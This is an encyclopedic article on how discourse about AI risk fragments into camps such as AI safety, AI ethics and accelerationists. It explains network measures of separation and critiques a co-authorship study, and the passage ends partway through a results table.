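# Fragmentation of online discourse about AI risk into isolated camps

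## The camps, their meeting places and the terms needed

People have argued in organised groups about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1990s, and after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 the argument spread to newspapers and governments. The participants fall roughly into several camps, which are groups that share a view of AI risk and are recognised as a side by their members or by others. If the camps no longer hear or believe one another, one camp may keep making a mistake that another could correct. There is little direct evidence on whether the camps have become isolated in this way. Open letters, interviews and participants' own histories show who the camps are and how they quarrel, but most research on separated groups online concerns party politics, so applying it to AI requires inference.

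### Who the camps are

AI safety means research and advocacy centred on loss of control, misuse and catastrophic outcomes from capable AI. Its moderate wing believes careful developers can make very capable systems safe enough, and wants safety research, testing and some regulation while development continues. Its pessimistic wing believes nobody knows how to control a system smarter than people, and wants companies to stop trying to build one.

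AI ethics means research and advocacy centred on fairness, accountability and the present social harms of AI. People in this camp believe that automated systems already harm people, especially those with little power, and want to hold the responsible companies accountable.

Accelerationists expect AI to bring abundance and discovery, want it developed as fast as possible, and regard most safety regulation as harmful. Open-source advocates think a few companies should not control the technology. They want developers to publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) so that anyone can run or alter the models.

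Sceptics of AI's capabilities believe that companies and the press overstate what the technology can do, and want policy to start from what present systems do. Some go further, such as the linguist Emily Bender, who also belongs to the AI ethics camp. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) denies that the term "AI" refers to any coherent set of technologies. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold the milder view that AI will transform society, but in the way electricity or the internet did. Others may share this view, but it is doubtful that Narayanan and Kapoor lead a camp. Justen points out in *A guide to the AI tribes* that nobody holds conferences or lobbies politicians on behalf of "AI as normal technology".

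### Separate origins

AI safety and AI ethics never formed one field, though journalists often describe them as the halves of a split. Justen, who works at a journalism centre that a large AI safety funder supports, traces AI safety to the Extropians mailing list of the mid-1990s. Its members hoped for a technological singularity, meaning a runaway growth of machine intelligence. One of them, the teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky, wanted to reach it as fast as possible. By 2001 he was trying to work out how to design a benevolent AI. He never found an answer that satisfied him, and he now wants AI development to stop. His blog grew into LessWrong, a forum about clear thinking where people took human-level AI seriously long before the press did.

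A second line comes through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways of doing good. Its early concern was extreme poverty. Open Philanthropy, the movement's richest funder (now Coefficient Giving), made AI risk an official focus in 2016 and has since put more than $530 million into it. The Yudkowsky line and the Open Philanthropy line correspond loosely to the pessimistic and moderate wings, and they disagree about Anthropic, the AI company that former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Many people close to Yudkowsky consider its staff hypocrites for building what they warn about, while many close to Open Philanthropy consider it a cautious developer whose example other developers may follow.

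*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) traces AI ethics to work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science. The field gained momentum in 2016 from findings of racial bias in facial recognition and prison sentencing tools. In December 2020 Google forced out Timnit Gebru, co-lead of its ethical AI team, after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that over 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 others signed a petition against her dismissal. Many in AI ethics had therefore seen a company punish one of their best-known colleagues for warning about language models before the debates of 2023 began.

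People on both sides reject the idea that the two camps were once united. In a July 2023 post quoted by OODA Loop, Bender objected that the word "schism" implies a whole that later broke. A long-time member of the AI safety community, writing in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, recalls that colleagues adopted the name "AI safety" around 2015 to make worries about extinction respectable by grouping them with problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Some then filed AI ethics under "short-term safety", although the fields were "almost entirely separate". Any lack of contact between them today may therefore have existed from the start rather than resulted from a breakdown.

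The accelerationists came last and defined themselves against effective altruism. The pseudonymous Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, on Twitter in May 2022, according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. In a conversation recorded in March 2023, *Twitter Spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, he explained that the founders chose the name to "troll" effective altruism. His founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, starts from thermodynamics and treats life as matter that organises itself to capture energy. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and others spread a simpler version, in which regulation mostly protects large companies from small ones and from open-source projects. Justen judges that fewer people use the e/acc label now than at its peak in 2024, and that the technology investors around the Trump administration have adopted its outlook.

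### Where they gather

Much of the debate within AI safety takes place on LessWrong and the EA Forum, the message board of effective altruism. AI ethics has its own academic conferences, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), which both began in 2018. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) notes that no peer-reviewed conference is devoted solely to AI safety. A LessWrong reader can go years without reading a FAccT paper, and a scholar who reads only conference proceedings will miss much of AI safety because its newest work often appears as preprints and blog posts.

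Accelerationists gather mainly on X. Justen calls the coalition that has formed around AI ethics "Bluesky AI", after the rival network where hostility to AI products is common. Latin Times reported that r/accelerate was founded as a pro-AI forum for Reddit users who found r/singularity and r/futurology too sceptical. 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* describes its moderators quietly banning pro-AI users who believed they had created a god. Every camp also has newsletters, and readers choose which individual writers to follow.

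### The pause letter

The camps clashed publicly over *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March 2023. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter's page lists 31,810 signatures. The first work cited in its notes is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper that led to Gebru's departure from Google.

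Within ten days, four of the researchers whose work the letter cited had objected, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023). Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of *Stochastic Parrots*, thought the letter's priorities served the institute's supporters, and said that ignoring harms already under way is a privilege. Bender called some of its claims "unhinged". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that both short-term and long-term risks should be taken seriously, and that citing a paper does not imply its authors endorse the letter.

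The letter also drew a joint reply, DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). The statement agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to mark synthetic media, and its writers had proposed some of them in 2021. But it complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations, in a passage quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* (2023). The statement argued that the harms are present ones, that they follow from what people and corporations do, and that regulators should pursue transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labour. Another passage, which Axbom (2023) reproduces, concerns the institute behind the letter more than its proposal. It says the writers were "not surprised" to see such a letter from a "longtermist organization". Longtermism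 is the view that the far future should weigh heavily in moral decisions, and Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* (2023) reported that critics trace its roots to eugenics.

Optimists attacked the letter too. *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, a column in the DeepLearning.AI newsletter, took the letter's success as proof that "doomers" were better than optimists at framing the debate.

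The letter's supporters and critics did not divide neatly into people worried about catastrophe and people worried about present harm. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, writing in Communications of the ACM, questioned 37 signatories and found that many neither expected a pause nor worried mainly about existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. They talked about misinformation, lost jobs, the power of large companies and the working conditions of people who label training data. Thirty-seven people cannot represent some thirty thousand, but their answers show that signing the letter is poor evidence of a person's worldview. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, one of the four objectors, disliked the letter but shared the concern about existential risk, and had co-written a paper on how present-day AI could worsen existential threats such as nuclear war.

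Later that year, scholars and practitioners of FAccT issued their own statement, which welcomed calls to develop AI in the public interest and pointed to years of research on AI's harms. Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind signed it, according to VentureBeat. Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, shared the statement and cited a working group that wanted urgent attention to both present harms and uncertain future risks.

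### Why two boxes fit badly

Bristow and colleagues wrote their paper in response to quarrels of this kind. They describe two stereotypes and challenge both. In the first, people in AI ethics care about social harm, see its causes as social and regard recent progress as hype. In the second, people in AI safety care about extinction, see a technical problem and believe the hype. Bristow and colleagues do find real differences between the groups. The deepest is a factual disagreement about how likely it is that someone will build AI that nobody can control. A person who puts the chance near zero will see money spent on the problem as waste, and may start to question the motives of those who ask for it.

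They object that people's opinions do not divide along the lines of the stereotypes. People also disagree about whether intelligence can be quantified, whether generative AI marks a step change, whether AI companies hold undemocratic power and whether open models are dangerous, and many hold a mix of positions that fits neither stereotype. Yet both groups tend to distrust the companies and support many of the same rules. In a 2024 abstract, Bristow and colleagues extend the objection to the dispute between accelerationists and the cautious. Their case rests on examples and argument rather than a survey, so it shows that exceptions exist but not how many. Researchers who sorted accounts on X have since found five clusters.

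A debate format that allows only two sides can hide disagreements within a side. At the Munk Debate on AI and existential risk, Tegmark and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued that AI research poses an existential threat, while Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. In *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, a LessWrong writer observes that the second team consisted of one "booster" and one "realist", who had little in common beyond their answer to that question.

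Researchers who sort people or papers into two groups can measure the distance between them, but they cannot discover a third group or tell whether they chose the most important division. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, for instance, count everything in the FAccT and AIES proceedings as AI ethics. Dori-Hacohen's paper on existential risk appeared at AIES, so by that rule it belongs to AI ethics. The rule is a sensible way to build a large collection, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh discuss its limits, but it counts some of the exchange between the fields as work within one of them.

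Dividing the discourse into two camps also hides disagreements within a camp. Tegmark's 2025 post *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* divided AI safety into people who want to race to superintelligence safely and people who do not want to race at all. He noted that heads of leading AI companies had signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk, while none of the US chief executives he approached would sign the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Several readers accepted the distinction but disliked the title. One of them commented that two incompatible strategies do not make two groups "in other important senses", and that asking people which side they are on may create the sides. Tegmark's defenders thought it worse to pretend that the conflict was only a difference of opinion. Both may be right, which is a problem for researchers because a questionnaire that asks people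 to name their side may also help, a little, to create the sides.

### Not hearing and not believing

"Echo chamber" is the usual name for a closed group, but *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (Nguyen, 2018) distinguishes two conditions that the name covers. In an epistemic bubble, members do not hear other views because their sources leave them out. This can happen without anyone intending it. People follow friends and colleagues, friends tend to think alike, and the resulting agreement makes everyone more confident than they should be. In an echo chamber, members do hear other views but have learned to distrust the people who hold them. Nguyen's full, strict definition requires that the group place unusually high trust in insiders, assign outsiders some fault such as dishonesty, and make belief in that fault a condition of membership.

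A safety researcher in a bubble, for example, might read LessWrong and a few laboratories' preprints and spend a year inventing a way to audit models that a FAccT paper had described long before. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn of such "rediscovered" ideas when the fields work side by side without citing each other. The researcher has nothing against FAccT, so sending her the paper would solve the problem.

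A group whose members believe that warnings of AI catastrophe are marketing by AI companies becomes an echo chamber if they use that belief to dismiss anyone who gives a warning. The belief has some force as an observation about incentives, and Bristow and colleagues list several ways in which such warnings help the companies. But when a safety researcher presents a new experiment, the group has already predicted that someone like him would bring something alarming, so members disregard his evidence and see their prediction as confirmed. Nguyen takes this mechanism from the philosopher Endre Begby, who calls it evidential preemption. Other camps hold views that could work the same way. Some accelerationists hear any call for safety rules as a bid by large companies to shut out competitors, and some people in AI safety have dismissed AI ethics as an argument about status.

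Information can open a bubble, but in an echo chamber it may strengthen members' distrust of outsiders, so an outsider has to earn trust before evidence can help. Nguyen's example is Derek Black, who was brought up to lead American white nationalists and began to change his mind after a Jewish fellow student kept inviting him to dinner. Both that case and the study of conservative talk radio behind the theory come from American politics. Nobody has shown that any AI camp meets Nguyen's full definition of an echo chamber, and Justen's remark that all of them have "some degree of echo chambers" is an insider's impression.

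Distrust can also be justified. Nguyen allows that an anti-Nazi in 1930s Germany was right to distrust most of the people around him. Distrust becomes a fault when someone discredits people merely because they are outsiders, whatever their record.

### Three questions

Asking whether the camps are isolated raises three questions, and each needs its own evidence. A survey of people's views can show whether they disagree. Records of who reads, cites or follows whom bear on whether they lack contact. Finding out whether they distrust each other requires seeing what people do with a claim once they know who made it. Nguyen criticises several studies for using data on contact to answer the question about distrust. The studies found that American liberals and conservatives visit many of the same news sites and concluded that echo chambers do not exist, when they had evidence only against bubbles.

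The two sides of the pause letter dispute disagreed only in part, since the critics endorsed some of the letter's recommendations. They also had plenty of contact. The institute cited the critics' paper, and the critics read the letter and answered it within days. But they did not trust each other, and more reading would hardly have changed that. The rediscovered auditing method is the opposite case, with no disagreement and no contact. The wings of AI safety disagree about whether anyone should build superintelligence at all, and they argue about it on the same forum.

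Distrust can also make contact between the camps harder to measure. Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their references because of "the sensitivity of the topic", and for the same reason did not name the people from both communities who commented on their draft. Counting the paper's citations and acknowledgements will therefore underestimate how much contact there was.

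## How separation between communities is measured

Contact is easier to count than disagreement or distrust, because people who follow, cite or answer one another usually leave a record. Researchers turn these records into a network, with each person as a point and each recorded contact as a tie, and ask how many ties join people from different groups. They choose whom to include, assign each person to a group, decide what counts as a tie, and compute a measure. They then compare the result with a null model, a randomised version of the network used to estimate what the measure would be by chance. Any of these choices can change the result. The measures can be computed for any groups, but most of what researchers know about how they behave on real data comes from political discussion on Twitter (now X) and Bluesky.

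Suppose a researcher collects people who publish on AI safety or AI ethics, assigns each to one of two camps, and finds 600 ties among them. Of these, 300 connect two safety people, 200 connect two ethics people, and 100 connect a safety person to an ethics person.

### Choosing and labelling the people

The way researchers select users limits what separation they can find. For *Political Polarization on Twitter*, Conover, Ratkiewicz and colleagues (2011) gathered tweets from the six weeks before the 2010 US congressional elections. They started with two hashtags, #p2 for progressives and #tcot for conservatives, and added others that tended to appear alongside them. This yielded more than 45,000 users, all of whom had tagged their posts for a political audience. They then analysed only the largest connected piece of each network. This is common practice, but it excludes anyone with no chain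 of ties to the main body, so the measurements leave out some of the most isolated users.

Researchers can label users by what they say about themselves, by how a human or a language model judges their posts, or by the links they share. In *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem*, Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues (2026) score users by the leaning of the news sites they link to. In the Twitter study, one of the researchers labelled 1,000 users as left, right or undecidable, and an outside judge relabelled 200 of them. The two agreed closely on who was left or right, but much less on who was undecidable.

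Labelling mistakes can make the camps look more mixed than they are. If one label in ten were wrong at random, the researcher in the example would count about 172 cross ties instead of 100. The count also depends on whether the researcher assigns people who work in both fields to one camp, labels them "mixed" or leaves them out.

### Measures that use totals

Homophily is the tendency of ties to connect people of the same kind, and researchers often report it as the share of ties that stay within a group. In the example, 500 of 600 ties do, so overall homophily is 83.3%. The figure for each camp is lower. Of the safety camp's 400 ties, 300 (75%) stay inside the camp, as do 200 of the ethics camp's 300 (66.7%).

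The overall share of ties that stay within a camp, 83.3%, is higher than either camp's own share because a cross tie counts once in the overall total but belongs to both camps' totals, which add up to 700 although there are only 600 ties. Cross ties therefore weigh more heavily in the group figures. This happens in any two-group network that has cross ties and some ties inside each group. If the researcher counts the ends of ties instead, the overall share falls between the two groups' shares. Safety people hold 700 ends, 600 of them on safety–safety ties (85.7%), and ethics people hold 500, 400 of them on ethics–ethics ties (80%), while the overall share is still 83.3%. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but one study's overall figure is not comparable with another study's group figure.

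The E-I index takes the external ties (E), which cross between groups, subtracts the internal ties (I), and divides by the total:

E-I index = (E − I) / (E + I) = (100 − 500) / 600 ≈ −0.67

The E-I index runs from −1, when no ties cross between communities, to +1, when all ties do. It equals one minus twice the overall homophily (the share of ties that stay within a community), so it contains the same information on another scale.

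Neither number takes account of chance. Safety people hold 700 of the 1,200 tie ends, or 58.3%, and ethics people hold 41.7%. If someone joined the ends at random, the share of ties within a camp would be about 0.583² + 0.417², or 51.4%. The assortativity coefficient, which Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, defines for any number of groups, corrects for this:

assortativity = (observed share − chance share) / (1 − chance share) = (0.833 − 0.514) / (1 − 0.514) ≈ 0.66

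A value of 0 means random mixing and 1 means that no ties cross between communities, so the example is about two thirds of the way from random mixing to complete separation. For comparison, Newman calculates a value of 0.62 for mixing by race among heterosexual partners in San Francisco in 1992.

The correction matters most when one camp is much larger or more active. If there are still 100 cross ties, but 490 ties join safety people to each other and only 10 join ethics people to each other, homophily is still 83.3% and the E-I index is still −0.67. But safety people now account for 90% of the tie ends, chance alone would keep 82% of ties within a camp, and assortativity falls to 0.07. The two camps are mixing almost at random, and most of the ethics people's ties are to safety people. For this reason, Niezink (2025) argues in *The E-I index uncovered* that an E-I value should be accompanied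 by the correct reference value.

Modularity is the observed share minus the chance share. In the example it is 0.833 − 0.514, or about 0.32. Dividing modularity by one minus the chance share gives assortativity (*Interior--Boundary Assortativity Profiles on Networks and Applications to SIS Epidemic Dynamics*, 2026). With two groups and undirected ties, modularity cannot exceed 0.5, so 0.32 is higher than it looks. Researchers also use modularity to find groups, by having an algorithm search for the grouping with the highest modularity.

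### Distance between people

Totals hide where the cross ties lead. The 100 in the example might reach a few ethics people at the edge of their field, or people whom everyone there works with. Cross-group path length can tell these cases apart. The path length between two people is the number of steps in the shortest chain of ties that joins them. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, a study of co-authorship, compare the average for pairs from different camps with the averages inside the camps:

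gap = L(safety, ethics) − [L(safety, safety) + L(ethics, ethics)] / 2

If the average chain took 4.2 steps between camps, 3.0 within safety and 3.4 within ethics, the gap would be one step. Calculating the gap requires the full list of who is tied to whom, so the totals in the example are not enough. The averages also leave out pairs that no chain connects. If a network has nearly split in two, the few cross-camp pairs still connected may be close together, which would make the gap look small. It therefore helps to report how many cross-camp pairs can reach each other at all, or within a set number of steps.

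### What counts as chance

The 51.4% in the example comes from treating each person's number of ties as fixed and their partners as random. A degree-preserving null model does the same for a whole network. A computer randomly rewires the ties many times, keeping each person's degree (their number of ties) the same, and computes the measure each time.

A label-shuffling null model keeps every tie in place and reassigns the same labels at random. *Are the different layers of a social network conveying the same information?* (2018) describes doing this 100 times and checking where the value for the real labels falls among the results. If it is more extreme than nearly all of them, the labels and the ties are probably related.

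The two models can give quite different baselines. If the example's network contains 160 safety people and 40 ethics people, label-shuffling would put about 68% of ties within a group by chance, because two people picked at random are usually both from safety. Rewiring would put about 51% within a group, because the ethics people have almost three times as many ties each as the safety people. The observed 83% exceeds both, but the separation would look about twice as large in a study that reported only the rewired figure as in one that reported only the label-shuffled figure. Niezink warns that researchers often misinterpret these tests for the E-I index and that the choice of null model can change the tests' results.

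Separation greater than a null model predicts may reflect academic disciplines rather than the camps themselves. Safety researchers may work mostly in computer science departments and ethics researchers in law or philosophy, and people tend to write with colleagues in their own department. Neither null model controls for this. A stricter one would shuffle camp labels only among people from the same discipline. Di Martino and colleagues use a similar restriction for a different purpose, shuffling reliability ratings only among news sources that share a platform and a political leaning.

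### When the labels come from the ties

Many studies have no labels showing which group each user belongs to, so they use an algorithm to divide the network into groups with few ties between them, then measure how separate those groups are. *Separating Polarization from Noise* (Salloum, Chen and Kivelä, 2021) tested eight measures used this way, including the E-I index and modularity. All eight gave high scores to random networks about as sparse as real Twitter networks, because an algorithm told to find two groups will find them even in a random network.

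One study's cases included a network of Finnish users who posted or retweeted under a hashtag about a trans law in 2019. The study scored polarisation from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum) by how rarely a random walk along the ties between users ended in the other group. The real network scored 0.68, but rewired versions of it averaged 0.74, so the high score does not by itself show a deep division. Scores were high because a few users on each side had so many ties that the walk tended to get stuck around them.

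Salloum and colleagues propose rewiring each network many times, rerunning the algorithm on every version, and subtracting the average score from the real network's score. They tried this on 203 Twitter networks that people had judged polarised or not by reading the tweets. The correction made all eight measures better at distinguishing polarised networks from the rest. The plain E-I index was among the best, though the choice of measure mattered little after the correction.

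Text labels can also be circular if the text used to label people is also used to identify their ties. Suppose a safety researcher and an ethics researcher write two papers together about auditing models for bias. A program that labels authors by counting keywords in their papers finds ethics vocabulary in both researchers' work, which moves the safety researcher closer to the ethics label. Their collaboration linked the two camps, but it may now count as a tie within ethics. Every joint paper makes its authors look more alike, so this method produces some homophily regardless of whom people prefer to work with. Roytburg and Miller label authors by keywords in the same papers that create their ties, so their results are open to this problem.

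A null model does not remove this kind of circularity. Co-authors get similar labels because they are labelled from the same papers, and shuffling the labels removes that similarity. The real network therefore appears more separated than the shuffled ones even if camps play no part in the choice of co-authors. It is better to take labels from another source, such as earlier papers, papers the pair did not write together, or a questionnaire.

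Studies of social media have the same difficulty. In *Politics and polarization on Bluesky* (2025), Salloum, Iannucci and colleagues used reposts to define the ties between users. Reposts could also affect the stance ratings, because a language model judged each user's stance from up to ten posts the user had written or reposted. The researchers compared these stances with groups found from the ties alone, and they caution that a network can split into clusters even when users across those clusters hold similar views.

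### How the tie changes the answer

Conover and colleagues built two networks from the same collection of tweets. One linked users to those they had retweeted, and the other linked users to those they had mentioned or replied to. The retweet network split into two clusters, one 93% right-leaning and the other 80% left-leaning. In the mention network, more than 97% of users belonged to a single, politically mixed cluster.

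Conover and colleagues found a modularity of 0.48 for retweets, close to the maximum for two groups, and 0.17 for mentions. They compared these values with those from 1,000 random rewirings of each network that preserved every user's degree. The retweet value was 11 standard deviations above the rewired average, and the mention value only about two. For hand-labelled users, they also calculated how often ties would cross the political divide if each tie kept its starting point but went to a random user. Retweets crossed at 3% to 5% of this expected rate, and mentions at 68% to 77%. The labels were based on the tweets themselves, which may have made retweets look a little more partisan than they were, but hardly enough to explain such a large difference.

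The same users would therefore have looked like two isolated camps in the retweet data but like participants in a fairly open argument in the mention data. Conover and colleagues suggest that some users caused the difference by adding their opponents' hashtags to partisan posts. Readers who saw these posts did not retweet them, but some replied. Left-leaning users eventually started a new hashtag, #p21, to avoid the posts.

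Nasim, Weber and colleagues (2022) explain in *Are we always in strife?* why such differences between replies and retweets are to be expected. People direct a reply to the post's author but a retweet to their own followers, and they are more selective about what they show their followers.

A follow shows what someone has asked to see. In *Bluesky*, Quelle and Bovet (2024) take it as a sign of interest in another user's posts, or sometimes of an acquaintance outside the platform, while a reply shows a shared topic but not necessarily agreement. They found that Bluesky users were politically closer to the people they replied to than to the people they followed, so reply networks are not always more mixed than follow networks. A follow also lasts until someone removes it, so it may connect a user to an account she stopped reading years ago.

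Co-authorship is a much more demanding tie, because two people who write a paper together have usually had to agree on a question, a method and a conclusion. A cross-camp paper is therefore good evidence of exchange, but the lack of one is weak evidence of isolation, because people can read each other closely for years without collaborating. Large author lists also distort the count. If ten people from one camp write a paper together, that single decision adds 45 ties to the camp's total. Rewiring the ties one by one treats them as 45 separate decisions and makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

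Citations can record influence between people who never meet. A single total doesn't show their direction, since 100 cross citations might be 50 each way, or 95 from one camp and 5 from the other. Authors also cite work to attack it, or because a reviewer asked them to.

A block is a negative tie, since it tells the platform to keep two accounts apart. Galbiati, Bono and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Blocking Whom?*, examined more than three million blocks on Bluesky from the summer of 2024. In only about 5% of cases, one of the users had followed the other, or liked, reposted or replied to the other's posts, in the preceding week. Most blocks therefore did not end a recent conversation. People block harassers and accounts whose content they dislike as well as political opponents, so a block between camps suggests distrust but does not prove it. Counting blocks as ordinary ties, however, would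 make two hostile camps look well connected. Salloum, Chen and Kivelä restrict their methods to positive ties, such as friendship, endorsement or agreement.

### Contact without exchange

Replies are hard to classify because they may be friendly or hostile. Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026), in *F*** You Biden*, collected direct replies to posts on X about the 2024 US presidential election and used a language model to assign posts and users to a party. Among the roughly 1.6 million replies with a party label on both sides, 59% went to a post from the other party, which gives an E-I index of about +0.18. Most of this apparent preference for opponents would arise by chance, because Republicans wrote most of the replies and Democratic posts received most of them. Random mixing would already send 55% of replies to the other party, and assortativity is about −0.07.

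By these measures, the parties mixed almost freely, but cross-party replies were more toxic. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median reply to a Democratic post scored 0.24 if a Republican wrote it and 0.16 if a Democrat did. Replies to Republican posts showed a similar gap, with Democrats' replies scoring higher. Singh and colleagues call the effect small, and many of the cross-party replies were presumably civil. *Cross-Partisan Interactions on Twitter* (Çetinkaya, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) found the change in tone mainly among Democrats, whose exchanges with Republicans were often more negative and less constructive than those within their own party.

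A hostile reply counts as contact because its writer has evidently seen something from the other side, so neither side is completely isolated. Exchange also requires someone to offer a reason or a fact and someone else to respond to it, if only to answer it. An insult offers neither, and most of these contacts end after one message. *Affective and interactional polarization align across countries* (2023) reports that on political Twitter, 8.2% of interactions between users on the same side were two-way, compared with 2.2% between users on opposite sides. A study of AI camps could measure exchange by counting only two-way replies, or by having someone read the replies and sort them by whether they address the original point.

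### What a tie cannot show

No network measure shows whether people read, understood or were influenced by the other side's work. In a citation network, the pause letter's reference to *Stochastic Parrots* would look the same as a citation between close colleagues. The network would not show that the paper's authors rejected the letter, or whether the letter's drafters had understood the paper.

Conover and colleagues found that users often met opposing views but almost never passed them on. The researchers thought it possible that opposing arguments left these users "unswayed". Some users may instead have changed their minds without telling their followers, which would produce the same network.

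A missing tie is just as hard to interpret, because reading leaves no public trace on most platforms. An ethics scholar who reads LessWrong every week but never comments looks as isolated as one who has never heard of it. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to ask what they read and have each explain the other camp's argument in terms that camp's members would accept.

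## Separation among researchers

Studies of academic papers give the most direct evidence of separation between AI risk camps because they examine AI safety and AI ethics themselves. However, they cover published work rather than online argument and leave out accelerationists.

### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller released their co-authorship study as a preprint in December 2025, and it appeared in conference proceedings the following July. They found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties stay within AI safety or within AI ethics.

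Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four cover machine learning in general and five cover natural language processing. The other three are FAccT, AIES and SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They left out preprints, partly because they have not been peer reviewed and partly because the same work might be counted twice.

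To find the relevant papers, they drew up 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, which matched 11,831 papers. In a test on 225 papers, the terms caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but the false-positive rates were 41% and 56%. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to keep only papers whose main topic was safety or ethics, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions; one agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

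The study defines "safety" broadly. The terms include "explainability", "distributional shift" and "validation", and the example of a safety paper in the model's instructions was a method for making language models produce less harmful content. Many of these authors may never have considered themselves part of the AI safety camp. The study therefore measures the distance between two literatures, which is related to, but not the same as, the distance between two camps.

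Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing its safety terms by its safety and ethics terms combined, so a pure safety paper scored 1 and a pure ethics paper scored 0. They found 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. They scored authors the same way, across all their papers, and limited the network to the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Of these, 1,233 were pure safety, 1,003 were pure ethics and 2,328 (51%) were mixed.

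### How the cross ties got their labels

Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". This description cannot be right, because just over half the authors in the network are mixed.

A second difficulty is that the definitions rule out ties between pure safety authors and pure ethics authors, yet 16.9% of the ties cross between the fields. A pure safety author has no paper in the collection with an ethics term, and a pure ethics author has none with a safety term. Any paper they wrote together would contain a term from at least one list, so at least one of them would no longer be pure.

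Mixed authors must account for all of those cross ties. Roytburg and Miller do not state how they assigned these authors, but it can be inferred from the results. Of the ties that involve a safety author, 73.5% stay within safety, and 68.2% of those that involve an ethics author stay within ethics. For every 100 cross ties, that implies about 277 ties within safety and 214 within ethics. Together these make up 491 of 591 ties, or 83.1%, which matches the reported overall figure. The same calculation also reproduces the overall figure for their other network, and for versions of the network without its best-connected authors. So the calculation counted every mixed author as either safety or ethics, presumably according to which field's terms they used more. Readers could confirm this from the public code.

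The 83.1% figure is the share of ties between researchers who lean the same way, many of whom have written about both subjects. This is far above the roughly 51% expected from random mixing, and gives an assortativity of roughly 0.66.

Some of that excess is circular, because the same papers determine both who is linked to whom and which side each author is on. For example, suppose every author has two papers, half of all papers are about safety and half about ethics, and authors have no preference between the two. Two people write a safety paper together. If an author's other paper is also about safety, that author counts as safety. If it is about ethics, the author is equally likely to be put on either side. Each author therefore has a 75% chance of counting as safety, and the pair has a 62.5% chance of ending up on the same side. Without the circularity, that chance would be 50%. The effect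 shrinks as authors write more papers, but it would not vanish.

Roytburg and Miller's second network is a fairer test. It links papers instead of people, with a tie between any two papers that share an author. One paper's terms do not determine another's, so most of the circularity disappears. About 71.2% of ties stay within a field, compared with about 52% expected by chance, and assortativity drops to about 0.40. More than half of the ties involving a safety paper connect it to an ethics paper.

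Roytburg and Miller attribute the lower figure to a few bridge authors, researchers whose collaborations link two otherwise separate communities. In their view, these researchers make the literature look more integrated than its authors are. This explanation has some merit, because one person with 20 papers adds 190 ties to the paper network, one for each pair of papers. But the lower figure may also be the better estimate.

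### The few who connect the fields

The study's other well-known claim is that contact between the fields is fragile and depends on a small number of people. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers and counted how many ran through the authors with the most co-authors. They found that 58.0% of the chains ran through the top 1% (about 46 people) and 88.1% through the top 5% (about 228 people). The abstract attributes a similar figure to 5% of papers, but the results count authors.

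Their own null models are evidence against this. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 5% of authors still carried 86.4% of the paths, so the division between the fields adds 1.7 percentage points. It adds more for the top 1%, but most of their share remains under shuffled labels, at 52.9% of the paths. A few people have so many co-authors that the shortest route between almost any two researchers passes through them, whatever either one works on. When Roytburg and Miller rewired the ties instead, the top 5% carried 77.0%, so the unequal number of co-authors explains most of the concentration by itself.

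The evidence of fragility has the same weakness. Roytburg and Miller removed the best-connected authors in batches and report that connectivity fell much faster than in the null models, but their figures do not show this. After they removed 200 authors, the share of paths through the top 5% had fallen from 88.1% to 50.8%. It fell from 86.4% to 47.5% in the null model with shuffled labels, and from 77.0% to 18.3% in the one with rewired networks. The top 1%'s share fell to zero after 100 removals, but it also did in both null models, probably because the top 1% were among those removed.

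Removing the 400 best-connected authors raised overall homophily from 83.1% to 90.7%, which suggests that prolific researchers cross the divide more than others. But this result is hard to interpret, because the remaining authors have fewer papers and their labels depend more heavily on the papers they share.

### How far apart the authors are

Roytburg and Miller also counted how many pairs of authors a chain of co-authors connects within a given number of steps.

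| Steps | Safety–safety pairs | Ethics–ethics pairs | Safety–ethics pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
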